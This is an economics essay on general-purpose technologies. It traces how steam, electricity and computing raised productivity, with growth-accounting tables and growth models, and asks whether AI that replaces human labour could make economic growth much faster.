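James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam power contributed to annual growth in output per worker in Britain. His method, growth accounting, adds two effects. The first is the effect of giving workers more steam power, measured as the growth of horsepower per worker multiplied by the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam engines. The second is the saving to the economy as each unit of power becomes cheaper.

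Between 1760 and 1800, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year. But steam engines earned only about 0.1 percent of national income, so the extra horsepower added just 0.004 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Cheaper power added another 0.005. The results for the whole period, in percentage points a year, are:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
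|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

In the thirty years to 1830, steam raised output per worker by about 0.6 percent in total. Its effect was largest in a period that began about 80 years after Watt's patent.

The main reason is that early steam power was expensive. Running one horsepower for a year in a Manchester textile mill cost about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Watt's engines worked at low pressure. High-pressure engines needed much less coal but stronger boilers, which textile mills could not get at a reasonable price until the 1840s. Engineers also did not fully understand why high pressure helped until physicists had worked out the theory of heat. Engines of the early twentieth century needed about one-fifteenth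 as much coal for a given amount of power as the engines that came before Watt's.

British mill owners could use water power instead of steam. In 1830, steam engines and water wheels each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain. By 1870, steam supplied about 2 million and water 230,000, but mining and cotton textiles still accounted for almost half the steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any. If a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes and have uses across most of the economy, steam did not qualify for at least sixty years after Watt's patent.

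Crafts did not measure spillovers, the gains to other industries for which steam-engine makers earned nothing, and these could be large. For instance, a smoother-running engine that reached Britain in 1861 may have made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in big factories and cities. But he expects most spillovers to have come after 1850, because the major advances in textile machinery before then were first developed for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Including spillovers would therefore increase the estimate of steam's impact but would not shift that impact earlier.

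The Industrial Revolution was under way well before 1830, so steam power can have had little to do with how it began. Mokyr reports that Lipsey and his co-authors agree, and treat steam as a relatively minor factor between 1760 and 1830, though it was no longer minor by the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Crafts's figures imply that British output per worker grew by a little over 1 percent a year from 1831 to 1873, so steam's peak contribution of 0.38 percentage points a year would be about a third of that growth.

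### Electricity and the rearranged factory

The world's first large central power station opened in New York in 1882. For about three decades before the end of the First World War, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. David and Wright attribute much of this jump to electricity, which by then had been sold commercially for nearly forty years.

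In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. When manufacturers first bought electric motors, they often used each one to turn a section of the old shafting, which drove a group of machines. This system, called group drive, saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. Under unit drive, which spread in the 1920s, each machine had its own motor.

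Most of the benefit came from redesigning factories. Without overhead shafts and belts to support, factories could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, instead of keeping those that used the most power close to the shaft. Materials moved faster and did not have to double back. A firm could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. These changes got more output from the same equipment, and capital per unit of output, which had been rising for decades, fell in fifteen of seventeen industry groups.

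Firms had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and it seldom paid to tear one down just to get a better layout. Power from the grid became much cheaper only after about 1914, when regional utilities built large stations and connected their networks. Investment was high in the 1920s, and firms building new plants could design them around electric motors. Electricity's share of the power in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

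Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing, as one would expect from a general-purpose technology such as electricity. But the labour market had also changed. More than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped them. By the early 1920s the hourly wage in industry, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective, kept workers for longer and had more reason to use them efficiently. David and Wright think that electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other, and that neither alone explains the decade's productivity gains.

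British factories electrified later than American ones, but quickly, and by the end of the 1930s they used electricity about as much. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937, and capital per unit of output fell, as it had in America. But the improvement was much smaller than in America, although the technology was the same. David and Wright suggest this was because American industry had more experience of paying high wages and could hire many more people with a secondary education. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity. So while the American 1920s are good evidence that a delayed surge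 in productivity can happen, they don't show that every general-purpose technology will produce one.

Kishtainy concludes that a general-purpose technology has its full effects only after a broad reorganisation of the economy, which takes time. The lag was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Two cases are too few to show that lags are getting shorter, especially since Crafts measured them from different starting points, a patent for steam and the first commercial power stations for electricity.

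### Slumps and surges

Several economists in the 1990s proposed that a new general-purpose technology first slows growth and then speeds it up. In their models, the technology is useless until firms have developed enough components to go with it. People move from producing goods to developing those components, so output falls. Once enough components exist, firms switch to the new technology and productivity surges. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg had industries adopt the technology one after another, which produced a series of these two-phase cycles before growth settled at a sustained pace. In other versions, the slump comes from machines and skills becoming obsolete, or from statistics that miss new goods.

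The prediction depends on some unrealistic assumptions. Most of the early models allow only one general-purpose technology at a time, so the whole economy rises and falls with it, but several are actually in use at once. In these models, everyone also recognises the technology when it arrives and can foresee its value over its whole life, whereas people were surprised by how far computers and the internet spread.

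Bekar and colleagues describe a later model, by Carlaw and Lipsey, that drops these assumptions. In it, one sector does basic research and occasionally discovers a general-purpose technology, another develops applications, and a third produces goods. Several technologies can exist together, each spreads slowly, and nobody knows in advance how useful any will be. In repeated simulations, a slump or surge sometimes follows a new technology, for example when two arrive close together or one is unusually powerful. More often, one technology is speeding up while another is slowing down, and the effects cancel out in the totals.

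Historical evidence for the slump is mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared American growth during the spread of electricity, which they date from 1894, and computing, which they date from 1971. Each technology had reached roughly a 1 percent share in the median industry by its starting date. Productivity growth was slow in the early years of both periods, but the second slowdown had begun more than a decade before 1971, so the arrival of computing cannot have started it. Railways, iron steamships and lasers show no clear slump followed by a surge.

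Steam does not fit the pattern well either. Some economists had suggested that late Victorian Britain's economy slowed because steam was running out of new uses before electricity was ready to replace it. But Crafts found that the fall in steam's contribution to total factor productivity after 1870 was only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In industry, the contribution from additional steam engines was still rising.

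More important for the long run, growth in Carlaw and Lipsey's model slows and then stops if no new general-purpose technologies arrive, because the existing ones and their applications eventually run into diminishing returns. Growth resumes if new ones start arriving again. This result follows from the model's assumption that every existing technology has limited room for improvement, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. In Crawford's fully automated economy, by contrast, growth continues after research ends.

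### Why most of them changed no era

A technology can be essential to growth without making it faster. When a country keeps adding machines of the same kind, each one adds less to output than the one before, and growth tends to slow. A new technology makes further investment worthwhile. If it exactly offsets the diminishing returns, growth continues at its old rate. Electricity and computing may both have been necessary to keep industrial-era growth at a few percent a year.

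In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson found relatively steady growth in estimates of world product from 1950 to 2003, with no short acceleration that he could attribute to any particular technology. The computer, the laser and the internet all came into use in those years. He points out that even a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex system usually makes only a small difference to the whole, and the world economy has more parts than any other system people have made.

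Each transition also raises the amount of extra growth needed to start the next era. In its best two decades, steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in Britain, nearly five times the growth rate of the whole world economy under farming. A few technologies of that size, arriving within a century or two and continuing to improve, could together have turned a farming economy into an industrial one, though none could have done it alone. Raising today's growth rate of 3.1 percent tenfold would require an extra 28 percentage points a year, more than seventy times steam's contribution.

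## What computing has done for productivity

The cost of computing has fallen far faster than the cost of steam power ever did. Yet in the roughly seventy years that computers have been in use, productivity growth in the United States, where firms adopted them early, has clearly picked up for only about ten. Economists disagree about whether computers matter less than older inventions, or whether much of their effect is hidden or still to come.

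### The falling cost of computation

In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported that a clerk with one of its machines could add a long column of figures in a minute and a half instead of nine minutes. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, from early calculators to modern computers. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with pencil and paper. Progress accelerated around 1944, as electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. By 2006 a computation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand in 1850, after adjusting for inflation.

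Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the series to 2022, using the prices of chips instead of whole computers. They looked separately at central processors, which run ordinary software, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do many identical calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs for video, but most AI now runs on them. Both studies report logarithmic rates, which come to the following in ordinary percentages:

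| Period | Hardware | Fall in cost per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1980 | Whole computers | 31% | 1.9 years |
| 1980–2006 | Whole computers | 47% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | Central processors | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | Central processors | 19% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | Central processors | 3% | 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 28% | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 17% | 3.7 years |

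The cost of computation fell by an average of 3 percent a year across four tests of speed, but on one of them it rose. Without that test, the average fall was about 9 percent a year.

### Solow's paradox and the surge

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line, which Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces to a piece in the New York Times Book Review, became known as Solow's paradox. According to official figures, output per hour in American business outside farming has grown at roughly these rates:

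| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| 1995–2004 | 3% | 23 years |
| 2005–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |

Productivity growth fell by almost half just as computers were spreading through offices. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews the usual explanations, including that computers were not really everywhere, because they were only a small part of the capital stock. Their share of American firms' investment in equipment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 percent in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. But firms replace computers every few years and keep buildings for decades, so computers can be a large part of spending and still be a small part of what firms own. If computers generate 2 percent of national income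 and their number grows by 15 percent a year, their contribution to annual growth in growth accounting is only 0.3 percentage points. Early steam engines added little to growth for the same reason.

Productivity growth then doubled. Research reviews cited by Coyle and Hampton attribute much of the American acceleration between 1995 and 2005 to computing. The industries that made computers became much more productive, and other industries gave their workers more computing equipment. Europe generally gained less.

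Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite an estimate that information technology has produced more than a third of the growth in American output per hour since 1974. That growth averaged a little under 2 percent a year, so computing contributed at least 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with 0.38 for steam in Britain at its peak. Computing has therefore probably done more for growth than steam did, but growth from other sources was too slow to keep the total above its 1950s and 1960s rate for long.

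Computing kept getting cheaper after the productivity surge ended. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not what limits productivity, partly because they date the slowdown in computing to after 2015. Their own estimates do not quite fit that date. The cost of central processors fell by 36 percent a year before 2005 but by only 19 percent a year afterward, and productivity growth slowed at about the same time. Even at the slower rate, though, costs halved every three or four years, so firms were hardly short of cheap computing. Their main conclusion, that firms struggle to use the technology well, is therefore more convincing than their dating of the slowdown.

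### Computing compared with electricity

In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau expected the years of slow productivity growth to end, as they had with electricity. They found that electricity had spread faster and more widely than computers. They dated the electricity era from 1894 and the computer era from 1971. Manufacturers' adoption of electricity had levelled off by 1929, about 35 years in, but firms were still rapidly increasing their use of computers after more than 30 years. Manufacturing industries also adopted electricity at about the same time, while computer adoption was less even. By 1975, six of the 62 sectors they studied had put more than 5 percent of their capital into computer equipment and software, but some others hardly began until after 1985.

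Computing outdid electricity on the other two criteria, improvement and further invention. Its price fell at least a hundred times as fast as electricity's had, and patents and trademarks increased much more. The rapid fall in price may have slowed adoption, because a firm that waits a year gets a much better computer for the same money.

They concluded that computing was the more revolutionary of the two technologies and that its full effect was still to come. In earlier work they had forecast faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. So far the forecast looks poor, since output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, not much more than half the rate of those two decades.

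### Gordon's case against computers

The economist Robert Gordon took the opposite view in a 2000 essay and in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He compares computing with inventions made mostly between 1870 and 1900: electric light and motors, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, running water and indoor toilets, and new chemicals and medicines. These changed how people ate, travelled, kept warm, stayed healthy and did housework. Computers mainly changed information, communication and entertainment, which are a much smaller part of life and of spending.

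Gordon also argues that many of the older gains could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet aircraft by about 1960 and has hardly become faster since. Piped water ended the work of carrying water from a well, which could not be ended again. Computing also brought one-time gains. Firms replaced typists, filing clerks and telephone operators from the 1970s onwards, and in the decade after 1995 they moved their catalogues, records and correspondence online. Once offices had changed over, better computers made less difference. On his account, the productivity surge of 1995 to 2004 was the main gain from computing and should not be expected to recur.

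His estimates of total factor productivity fit this account. Productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, 1.0 percent between 1994 and 2004, and 0.4 percent in the following decade. He also asks readers whether they would rather give up every invention since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets, and most people would keep the water and toilets.

That choice is a good reminder of how much the older inventions did, but it compares a decade of improvements in computing with the whole of modern plumbing. It also tests what people value rather than what raises measured output. Gordon's historical comparison is stronger than his forecast, because the forecast assumes later computers will only be better versions of the ones he studied. His record ends in the mid-2010s, when computers could not yet write a working program from a description in ordinary English.

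### Hidden investment, unmeasured benefits and unfinished adoption

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a more hopeful explanation, which they call the productivity J-curve. As *The Agentic Economy* (2026) summarises it, firms must redesign processes and reorganise work before the gains from a general-purpose technology become visible, so its early years can look unproductive.

Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of goods a year. Five of them then spend a year redesigning everyone's work around new software. Statisticians count 100 workers and 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, even though the five have produced something valuable. If the new methods allow all 100 to produce 4 percent more the next year, measured output rises from 95 to 104, an increase of more than 9 percent, although the methods improved productivity by only 4 percent. The statistics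 understate progress while firms are investing and overstate it afterwards, and on a graph the dip and recovery look like a J.

Hidden investment in computing has been large. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* (Bresnahan, 2002) estimates that buyers of information technology spend three to ten times as much as sellers on technical work, such as writing software for their own use. Finding new business uses and reorganising around them costs three to ten times as much as all the technical work combined. These estimates imply that for every dollar sellers spend on inventing the technology, users spend between about $15 and $120 on making it useful. The range is too wide to give a reliable total, but even at the low end, users bear most of the cost.

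Bresnahan also describes his study with Shane Greenstein of large firms that moved away from mainframe computers in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The first to switch were the firms that could do so most easily, even when others had more to gain, and falling prices do not remove the difficulty of switching.

The J-curve explains the slow growth before 1995 better than the slowdown after 2004. By 2004 firms had been reorganising around computers for decades, so the curve should have been rising. It could explain the second slowdown only if firms had begun another, larger round of hidden investment. This may have happened with cloud computing and early AI, but a theory that allows for a new dip whenever growth slows is hard to test.

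Other economists suspect that the statistics miss much of what computing produces. People value free services such as search and online maps highly, but a service with no price adds little to measured output. Official price indexes also understated how fast chips were improving. Between 2005 and 2015 the American index for chips fell by about 5 percent a year, while Coyle and Hampton found a fall of 19 percent a year for central processors.

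Such errors explain a slowdown only if they grew over time. The gap between the official index and Coyle and Hampton's figure for central processors was wider before 2005 than after, so correcting it would raise growth most in the years when measured growth was already high. But they also cite a study that counts transistors and finds a smaller boom in chip output in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown later. Still, if output per hour had continued to grow by 3 percent a year after 2004, it would have been about 25 percent higher in 2019 than it was. To explain that whole shortfall, new unmeasured benefits would have to be worth a quarter of everything American businesses produced.

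Unfinished adoption is more plausible. Coyle and Hampton cite evidence that only a minority of firms manage to use digital technology to become more productive. In 2020, 14 years after Amazon began selling cloud computing, just over half of British businesses were buying any. If the other firms catch up, productivity will rise for years without any new invention, although the firms that have waited longest may have the least to gain.

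### Are specialised chips ending the cycle?

Thompson and Spanuth doubt that computing will remain a general-purpose technology. For decades, nearly everyone used similar processors, so the feedback that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described worked across the whole economy. But annual growth in performance per dollar fell from 48 percent between 2000 and 2004 to less than 10 percent after 2008. When they wrote, a factory for the most advanced chips cost about $7 billion, and only three of the 25 companies that made such chips around 2000 still did.

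Slower progress in ordinary processors makes specialised chips more attractive. Suppose that a chip designed for one task is ten times as fast as an ordinary processor but does not improve. If ordinary processors get faster by a fraction g each year, they catch up after ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years. That takes about six years at 48 percent a year and 24 years at 10 percent. At the faster rate, few firms would pay to design a specialised chip, because it would soon lose its advantage.

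Each user who switches to specialised chips takes money away from ordinary processors, which then improve even more slowly, so more users leave. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane for tasks that suit specialised chips, such as AI, and a slow lane for everything else. A task suits these chips if it consists of many similar calculations that can be done at the same time. Improvements in one lane would do little for the other.

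The price figures for 2015 to 2022 support Thompson and Spanuth's prediction of two lanes, since GPUs continued to get cheaper much faster than central processors. In 2007 a GPU cost about $1,160 for each trillion calculations per second, and in 2024 about $20. But the AI boom has gone against their expectation that users of specialised chips would replace them less often and settle for older manufacturing methods, leaving less money for the most advanced factories. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, released new generations in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and Baily and colleagues describe a surge in spending on AI chips and data centres.

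Specialised chips have also become useful for many more tasks. A chip for mining Bitcoin does one job, but a GPU that runs a large AI model can help to write a contract, translate a letter or correct a program. More specialised hardware now runs more general systems. Through AI, many users who seemed stuck with slowly improving general-purpose processors can benefit from the faster chips, though a payroll database that runs on central processors still gets little from a better GPU. The feedback between makers and users of chips has therefore continued, funded mainly by AI.

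### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

In a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and computer code, is like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb's effect on growth faded. The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, is their example of a general-purpose technology, and the microscope improves research itself.

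Economists call a tool like the microscope an invention of a method of invention. Baily and colleagues trace the term to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1925. Economists' use of the idea goes back to *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), which studied why farmers in some American states planted hybrid maize seed years before others. To make a hybrid, breeders fertilise maize plants with their own pollen for at least four years, select the best of the resulting lines and cross them. The hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary maize. In Iowa, their share of the maize acreage rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, but parts of Alabama did not reach 10 percent until after 1948.

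Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn later partly because a hybrid that did well in Iowa could fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region, so Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". The method made better seed possible everywhere, but seed companies went first to the regions where they expected the largest profits, as Griliches (1960) noted in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*.

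A method of invention need not be general-purpose. Hybrid breeding led to a long series of new varieties, but nearly all of its effect was on farming. A technology that is both general-purpose and a method of invention would have a much wider effect, and Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both.

The paper's evidence that AI helps with research was still thin in 2025. Scientists made up 0.9 percent of American workers but accounted for an estimated 6.4 percent of requests to Anthropic's Claude. However, only 0.9 percent of all requests were for help with scientific discovery itself. An early version of the paper also cited a study that reported much faster discovery of new materials, until the study author's institution questioned whether it was true. The evidence is stronger now that AI systems have helped solve long-open problems in mathematics.

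Wide use was the weakest part of the case for calling generative AI general-purpose. In mid-2025, about 9 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used any kind of AI to produce goods or services. An earlier survey by the consulting firm McKinsey had found 72 percent, but it covered mostly large companies and counted the use of AI in any part of the business.

Baily and colleagues expect a noticeable gain in productivity, but they warn that growth may not rise above its recent rate. Earlier advances in computing, including older forms of AI, already contribute to that rate. If their effect is fading, generative AI must make up for that loss before it can raise growth above that rate.

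### A late form of computing or its successor?

*AI and the Economy* (2026) classifies AI as a general-purpose technology because it meets the usual three criteria. But personal computers also met those criteria, and few people would call them a separate technology from mainframes. AI would need to differ from computing in some important way to count as a separate technology.

AI has its own source of improvement in better algorithms. According to Baily and colleagues, these halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months until 2024, in addition to any savings from cheaper chips. AI still depends on computers, but that alone does not make it a late form of computing, just as depending on electricity does not make computers a late form of electricity.

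On the other hand, AI is software that runs in data centres, reaches people through their existing phones and laptops, and learned much of what it can do from text on the internet. The first firms to use machine learning widely, such as Amazon and Google, had built their businesses around computers from the start. AI's role in research doesn't set it apart from earlier computing either, because Baily and colleagues also list the mainframe and the personal computer as inventions of a method of invention.

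If AI is a late form of computing, firms have already done part of the reorganising it requires, so the gains could arrive sooner than they did with electricity. If it is a new technology, its largest effects may depend on changes that firms have hardly begun, and Gordon's evidence that computers were running out of good uses is less relevant to it.

If AI is a separate general-purpose technology, computing cannot be the last one, because AI appeared within about eighty years of the first electronic computers. *AI and the Economy* and Baily and colleagues both list the internet separately from the computer. By that count, the computer had a successor before generative AI existed, and only the newest technology on the list could still be the last.

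## The argument that computing will drive the next transition

Computing has added at least 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour, but raising world growth tenfold would take about 28 points. Better computers of the familiar kind will not close that gap. The argument that computing will nevertheless start a new era is about labour, and it has four premises:

1. Only a change that touches most of the economy can start a transition.
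2. Human labour is the input on which most of the economy depends.
3. Computers have mostly made labour more valuable, but they can come to replace it.
4. An economy that can manufacture its workers will grow much faster than one that cannot.

Hanson made this argument in his IEEE Spectrum article. Growth economists have since worked out in detail how manufactured labour would affect growth, and they disagree most about this effect.

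### Can a small sector start a transition?

Hanson points out that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity in rich countries. Manufacturing is less than 10 percent of the American economy, so he does not expect even nanotechnology that made factories very cheap to start a new era.

If each sector keeps a constant share of total income, and productivity in a sector with share s rises by a factor of m, total output rises by a factor of m^s. A tenfold productivity gain in a sector with a tenth of output therefore multiplies the total by 10^0.1, or 1.26, which is less than eight years of growth at the 2026 rate. A tenfold gain in the productivity of labour, which receives about two thirds of income, multiplies the total by 10^(2/3), or 4.6.

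But shares do not always stay constant. When food becomes ten times cheaper, people do not eat ten times as much, so food takes a smaller share of their spending. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to whatever has become cheaper. The simple rule assumes an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, the tenfold gain in the small sector adds only 10 percent to output, and even an infinite gain would add only 11 percent. If it is 2, the tenfold gain adds 48 percent, and larger gains could raise output without limit.

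Farming and industry do not fit easily with Hanson's premise because both began very small. Anyone who judged the first farms or steam engines by their share of the economy would have dismissed them.

Farming spread by replacing foraging. If farmers had started as 1 percent of the population and doubled every 900 years while the number of foragers stayed the same, they would have outnumbered foragers after about 6,000 years. Industry instead grew alongside farming, because people kept wanting more manufactured goods long after they had enough food.

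The premise is therefore more convincing if it requires that a new activity be able to spread through most of the economy, wherever it starts. Cheap energy still fails this test, because electricity alone cannot teach a class or repair a roof. Computing would fail it too if computers only did what they have done so far. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put American spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of output. Computing can start a transition only by doing the work that people now do in the rest of the economy.

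### Is labour one input?

Hanson calls human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the rest is an indirect return to labour, such as the profits of a company its founders spent years building. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek.

But the two-thirds figure covers both mental and physical work, and software that can replace a tax adviser cannot replace a roofer. If mental work earned half of all wages and AI made only that work ten times as productive, output under the simple rule would rise by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, instead of 4.6.

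Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, similarly distinguish cognitive tasks from physical ones. Even if machine intelligence grew without limit, output would remain limited as long as physical tasks were essential and productivity in them did not improve. They consider it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential. However, a superintelligent machine might find ways to make physical work more productive too, such as by designing better robots.

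Labour as a whole is therefore broad enough to start a transition, but the mental work that today's AI can do may not be. The argument depends on computers also being able to control machines that can care for people, build, clean and carry, or at least to invent such machines quickly.

### From complement to substitute

Machines have been replacing people in particular tasks for centuries without putting most people out of work. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as points on a landscape. Tasks at which people have the greatest advantage, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and those that machines do better are under the sea. As machines become cheaper or more capable, the sea rises and covers more tasks.

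Automation affects wages in two ways. People lose the work that machines take over, but the work that machines can't yet do often becomes more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more because a better design now improved far more cars. So far, the gains have generally outweighed the losses.

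Hanson argues that this could change if machines were close to being able to do a large group of tasks. A small further improvement would then automate much of the economy at once. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he compares people with horses. Carriages made horses more useful, but cars later replaced them.

He expected the plateau because he guessed that the best chance of human-level AI within a century was whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record every part of every neuron, then run a model of it on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. An emulation would have roughly the same abilities as the person it copied, so its cost relative to human labour would be similar for most tasks, and it would become worth using for nearly all of them at about the same time.

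Today's AI instead learns from text, images and other data. Developers can copy it even more easily than Hanson imagined, but its abilities are much less like a person's. It can solve extremely hard mathematics problems but is weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Many jobs therefore include some tasks that AI can do well and others that it can't. AI can make people in those jobs more productive for some time before it replaces them, if it ever does.

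Hanson's argument does not require emulation. He thought any machines that could do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough. But without a plateau, there is less reason to expect the change to be sudden.

People have also moved into new kinds of work as machines took over old ones. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that new tasks might appear as fast as machines take over existing ones, so that labour keeps its share of income. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that have all of them can do any new task a person could do. This is a good reply for machines that match every human ability, but it does not show how close AI is to matching them.

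### Labour that factories can make

Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up if machines did most of the work. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one. He thinks this alone could double or quadruple growth. The price of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so machine workers would keep getting cheaper. And as the economy grew faster, people would use more computers and spend more on improving them.

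The standard model of economic growth shows the effect of making workers. Output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is capital's share of income. Writing g for a growth rate, we get:

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1 − α)·g_L

Suppose that the number of workers is constant, so g_L is zero. If people always invest the same share of output, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run. Calling that rate g gives g = g_A + αg, and therefore:

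g = g_A / (1 − α)

Growth leads to more growth because extra output can be invested in capital. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which funds 1 percent more capital. That capital raises output by a further α percent, which funds α percent more capital, and so on. Output rises in total by 1 + α + α² + …, or 1/(1 − α), percent. When machines take over work from people, α rises, so more of each gain carries over to the next.

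If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is:

| Capital's share of income (α) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, roughly today's share | 1.5% | 47 years |
| 1/2 | 2% | 35 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7 years |
| 0.95 | 20% | 4 years |

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work and only natural resources, which earn 5 percent of income, are in fixed supply. Capital's share of income then rises from 33 to 95 percent, and the growth rate rises more than tenfold. If nothing were in fixed supply, machines could keep multiplying without any new technology. With new technology, the growth rate would keep rising.

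The economy could take a long time to reach these rates, though, because it would first have to build the machines. Suppose capital's share suddenly rises from one third to 0.9, people keep investing the same share of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth rises at once from 1.5 to 2.4 percent, but it takes about fifty years to reach 5 percent and a century to reach 7. People might invest more in response to higher returns, which would shorten the wait.

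The formula also fits the past poorly. Aghion and colleagues point out that it implies growth and the capital share should rise as machines take over more work. In the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, despite much automation. This could be because new tasks kept appearing, or because the tasks that machines had not yet taken over were hard to do without. In either case, the formula is a better guide to nearly complete automation than to the partial automation seen so far.

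### Hanson's model and the price of a worker

Hanson's formal model also includes the falling price of computers. It divides labour into people and machines that can replace them, and treats computers separately from other capital. He assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years. While intelligent machines are too expensive to use, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once they are cheap enough to replace people, output grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

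In this model, growth is slower but still very fast if customers still want people to do some jobs, such as serving them in a restaurant. When human labour keeps a fifth of its original weight in production, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18.

Two of the assumptions that Hanson calls conservative now look generous. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation on GPUs took 3.7 years to halve between 2015 and 2022. With that figure, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 26 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.6 years, though better software could make up the difference. He also assumes that the economy can build new capital instantly, so his model leaves out the long wait for enough machines.

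In another version of the model, technology improves as people gain experience of using it. Reducing labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Hanson preferred the simpler version because it was more conservative. Another reason to prefer it is that small errors in measuring the economy could completely change the more sensitive version's forecast.

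In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how cheap an artificial worker would have to be for the economy to grow explosively, which they define as at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. Their calculation assumes that technology stops improving. If a computer needs 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain, and software is as efficient as the brain, an artificial worker costs about $15,000 at the chip prices they used. At that cost, an economy that invested at least 20 percent of its output in machines and artificial workers could grow explosively.

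The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an artificial worker would cost $150,000, which is too much for explosive growth. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Cheaper chips would help, but it is demanding to assume that software can match the brain's efficiency at everything a worker does.

### If machines also do the research

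So far, technology has improved at a fixed rate in these calculations. If machines could also do research, faster growth would pay for more research, and technology would improve faster.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth accelerated until about 1880 through the loop Kremer described, in which more people produced more ideas, those ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people. People in the richest countries then began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so higher output no longer led to more people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore the loop if the economy used its output to build more AI systems that do research.

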